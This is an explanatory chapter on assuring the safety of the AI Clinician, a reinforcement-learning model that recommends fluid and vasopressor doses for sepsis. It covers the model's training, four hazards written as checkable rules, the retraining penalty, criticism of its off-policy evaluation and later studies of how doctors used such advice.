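Researchers could check each output of the retinal and hip fracture software against expert grading or surgical records. A drug dose may have no such check, even after treatment, because nobody sees what a different dose would have done for the same patient. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, faced this problem with the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. They listed four kinds of clearly dangerous decision, measured how often the model and human doctors made them, and retrained the model to avoid them.

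Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Blood pressure often falls, and intensive care doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but excess fluid builds up in the body and can also damage them. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg. But according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, no single target suits every patient, and specialists still debate how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Nobody can therefore specify the correct dose for every patient.

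### How the model learned from hospital records

The AI Clinician dates from 2018 and comes from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Such software usually learns by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients, so the researchers used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital:

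1. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, described each block with 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and sorted the blocks into 750 patient states.
2. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, ignoring any move that occurred fewer than five times.
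4. They set a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.
5. The software calculated the value of every action in every state, and the model recommends the action with the highest value.

The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

Here T is the probability of moving to s′, R is any reward on arrival, and V is the value of continuing from there with the best actions. The factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Without that factor, an action that leads to 80 per cent survival has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and each percentage point of survival adds 2.

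The researchers then tested the model on the records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the US. They estimated the value of its recommendations at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given.

### Four hazards written as rules

Festor and colleagues followed parts of AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case. They had no expert consensus on dosing and no simulator good enough to explore the limits safely, so they relied on clinical experts and published research. They looked for ways patients could receive too little or too much of each drug, and the experts refined the definitions of these hazards over several rounds. The definitions could use only conditions that the hospital database recorded.

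| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure, which can lead to organ failure and death | Mean pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour |
| Excessive pressure, which can lead to bleeding and stroke | Mean pressure above 95 | The highest level of vasopressor, above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute |
| Untreated fluid shortage | Mean pressure of 55 or less, and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid |
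| Fluid overload, which can lead to organ failure | Mean pressure of at least 75, central venous pressure of at least 15, and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The highest level of fluid, above 240 ml an hour |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The researchers call it a poor measure but the closest available in the data.

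The hazard of untreated low pressure can be written as a rule:

*If the patient's mean pressure is below 55 mm Hg, the recommendation shall include some vasopressor or more than 20 ml of fluid an hour.*

In symbols, with v for the vasopressor dose and f for the fluid rate:

MAP < 55 ⇒ v > 0 or f > 20

A tester can check any recommendation against this rule without knowing the best dose. The rule is a partial specification, like the constraints proposed for pedestrian detectors, but it is easier to check because a monitor measures blood pressure directly. If two of the five fluid levels are at or below 20 ml an hour, the rule excludes only two of the 25 actions. The model can still recommend the highest level of both drugs, and a tiny dose of vasopressor is enough to comply.

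### Comparing the model with doctors

The researchers applied the definitions to 984,269 data points from the same Boston database.

| Hazard | Data points with the patient at risk | Unsafe decisions by doctors | Model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) | Lower |
| Excessive pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) | Lower |
| Untreated fluid shortage | 661 | 356 (53.9%) | No significant difference |
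| Fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) | Lower |

"Lower" means that the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The test compares the model's rate of unsafe decisions, p₁, with the doctors' rate, p₂, at the N points where patients were at risk:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ N), where p is the average of the two rates

A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as significant. For untreated fluid shortage, N is so small that the rates would have to differ by about 5 percentage points to be significant. Because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the tests at a range of thresholds.

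The test treats the decisions as independent, but successive readings from one patient are often very similar, so the results look more certain than they are.

The doctors' rates also raise doubts about the definitions. Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, but mostly in patients who were otherwise less ill, so some may have tolerated it deliberately. Other patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment. The researchers tried to exclude such patients but expect some remained. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages.

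The comparison therefore shows that the model broke these rules less often than doctors did, but not that it would harm fewer patients. The researchers did not compare patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions, so they had no estimate of P2, the chance that a hazardous situation leads to harm.

### A penalty of 30 points

The original reward depended only on whether the patient survived. Festor and colleagues added a 30-point penalty whenever a doctor's recorded decision met one of the four definitions, then retrained the model on the same kind of records. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

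Suppose the original model estimates a value of 60 for giving nothing to a patient with very low blood pressure and 50 for giving a vasopressor, so it recommends giving nothing. The penalty lowers the value of giving nothing to 30, so the retrained model recommends the vasopressor. But if the vasopressor's value were only 20, the retrained model would still recommend giving nothing. The 30-point penalty corresponds to 15 percentage points of survival on the 2018 scale, so the model can still recommend an unsafe action if it estimates from the records that the benefit is larger than that.

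| Decisions by | Unsafe decisions | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12 per cent fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors and 6 per cent fewer than the original model. The doctors' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may have met the definitions of two hazards, or the published total may have been added up wrongly.

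These figures come from the training data. They show that the penalty changed the model's recommendations, but not that the improvement would carry over to new patients. They also cover only situations that arose under the doctors' treatment, so the model was never tested on the results of its own doses.

Retraining lowered the model's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining made the model safer without substantially reducing its performance. Some of the fall is unavoidable because the new reward subtracts penalties. But the estimates are hard to believe. If the scale still runs from −100 to +100, a value of 99.5 means that almost every patient survives and 0 means that half die, yet only about 19 per cent of the Boston patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days.

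A simple filter could do more than the penalty. The software has the patient's recorded blood pressure and the dose it is about to recommend, so it could block any recommendation that breaks one of the four rules and offer the next best. That would reduce the count to zero. The filter would also block justified exceptions, such as a high target blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, so doctors would need a way to override it.

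### Where the rules are silent

Patients were at risk of one of the four hazards at no more than 158,028 of the 984,269 points. At the other 84 per cent, no dose could break a rule. None of the rules applies to a mean pressure between 55 and 75, a range that includes the traditional target of 65. If a patient's pressure stayed at 70, the model could recommend the highest level of vasopressor in one block and none in the next without breaking a rule.

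Festor and colleagues say that a fully developed system would need to cover many other hazards, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. With their method, a team can add a penalty for each new hazard and retrain the model. But the team first has to think of the hazard, and the database has to contain the information needed to detect it.

It is more defensible to rely on experts to identify dangerous doses than ideal ones. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used six simulated sepsis patients and rated treatment recommendations for them as safe or unsafe. Intensive care doctors who tried the cases showed 93 per cent agreement with the ratings. This suggests that doctors can agree on what is unsafe even where they disagree about the best dose, although the researchers chose typical cases.

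One missing hazard is overtreating a dying patient. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that current models can't distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis that is part of dying, and that historical records bias them towards more aggressive treatment. The low-pressure rule could add to this bias, because it counts a decision to stop treating such a patient as an error.

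### The dispute over the original model

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the most detailed criticism of the 2018 model in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They noticed that a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher in the original paper's results than the doctors' actual treatment.

The explanation lies in off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients whom doctors treated differently to estimate how well a policy would perform. The researchers gave each recorded stay a weight that depended on how closely the doctors' doses matched the model's. For every block, they multiplied the weight by the probability that the model would choose the recorded dose, divided by the probability that doctors would. For this calculation, they assumed that the model followed its recommendation 99 per cent of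 the time and chose among the other 24 actions 1 per cent of the time.

Suppose doctors treating patients in a certain state give the recommended dose half the time and one other dose the rest of the time. A match multiplies a stay's weight by 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, while a mismatch multiplies it by about 0.0008. One mismatch therefore makes a stay count about 2,400 times less than a match would, so the estimate depends mainly on patients whose treatment nearly always matched the model's recommendations.

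A policy of never treating is scored mainly on patients who needed no drugs, so it scores well. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician's score has the same bias. A very sick patient who dies despite good treatment counts against the doctors, but hardly affects the model's score if the model would have chosen other doses. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) likewise warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could receive a misleadingly high score.

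Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the model from data on 5,366 patients. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. They also objected to the four-hour blocks. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one block, the block's summary may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the model could learn to recommend the drug for patients who don't need it.

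Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that their critics had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient proves nothing. They agreed that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but pointed out that their model gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. They accepted that four-hour time steps are coarse, and described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device.

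The reply is convincing about the rebuilt model but less so about the scores. The AI Clinician treats more patients with vasopressors, which rules out the crudest form of the bias, but its score could still depend on patients who were easier to treat. The team calls off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem". *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that the method can also underrate doctors, because they may know things about the patient that are not in the database.

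### Tests with doctors

Imperial College London next planned to test the model in hospitals. In the first study, *AI Clinician XP1*, researchers would run it in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in "shadow mode", without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. According to the registration of the second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, the shadow test was completed, with off-duty doctors reviewing batches of patient data. In XP2, researchers would use the model at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. The registry entry for XP2, last updated in February 2023, gave June 2023 as the completion date, and a later copy lists the study's status as unknown. Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study.

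In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians used a tool based on the AI Clinician to make decisions about real patient cases. They often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. This could make a rule about combined doses ineffective. Suppose a patient has very low blood pressure, and the model satisfies the low-pressure rule by recommending a vasopressor and no fluid. A doctor who gives no fluid, as advised, but delays the vasopressor leaves the low pressure untreated.

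Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis model in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, and a panel of five experts judged which treatments were best.

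| Advice shown | Decisions that chose a best treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians did not perform significantly better or worse with any of the three kinds of advice than with no advice, but they performed significantly better when the advice recommended a single treatment than when it listed options to avoid. They would have scored only 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the recommended treatment, so they often improved on poor advice.

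The options to avoid resemble a list of forbidden actions, but they came from the model's mortality predictions rather than experts' definitions of hazards, and some were good treatments. When this advice was poor, physicians chose the treatments it warned against 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent without advice. A wrong prohibition can steer doctors away from a treatment that would have helped.
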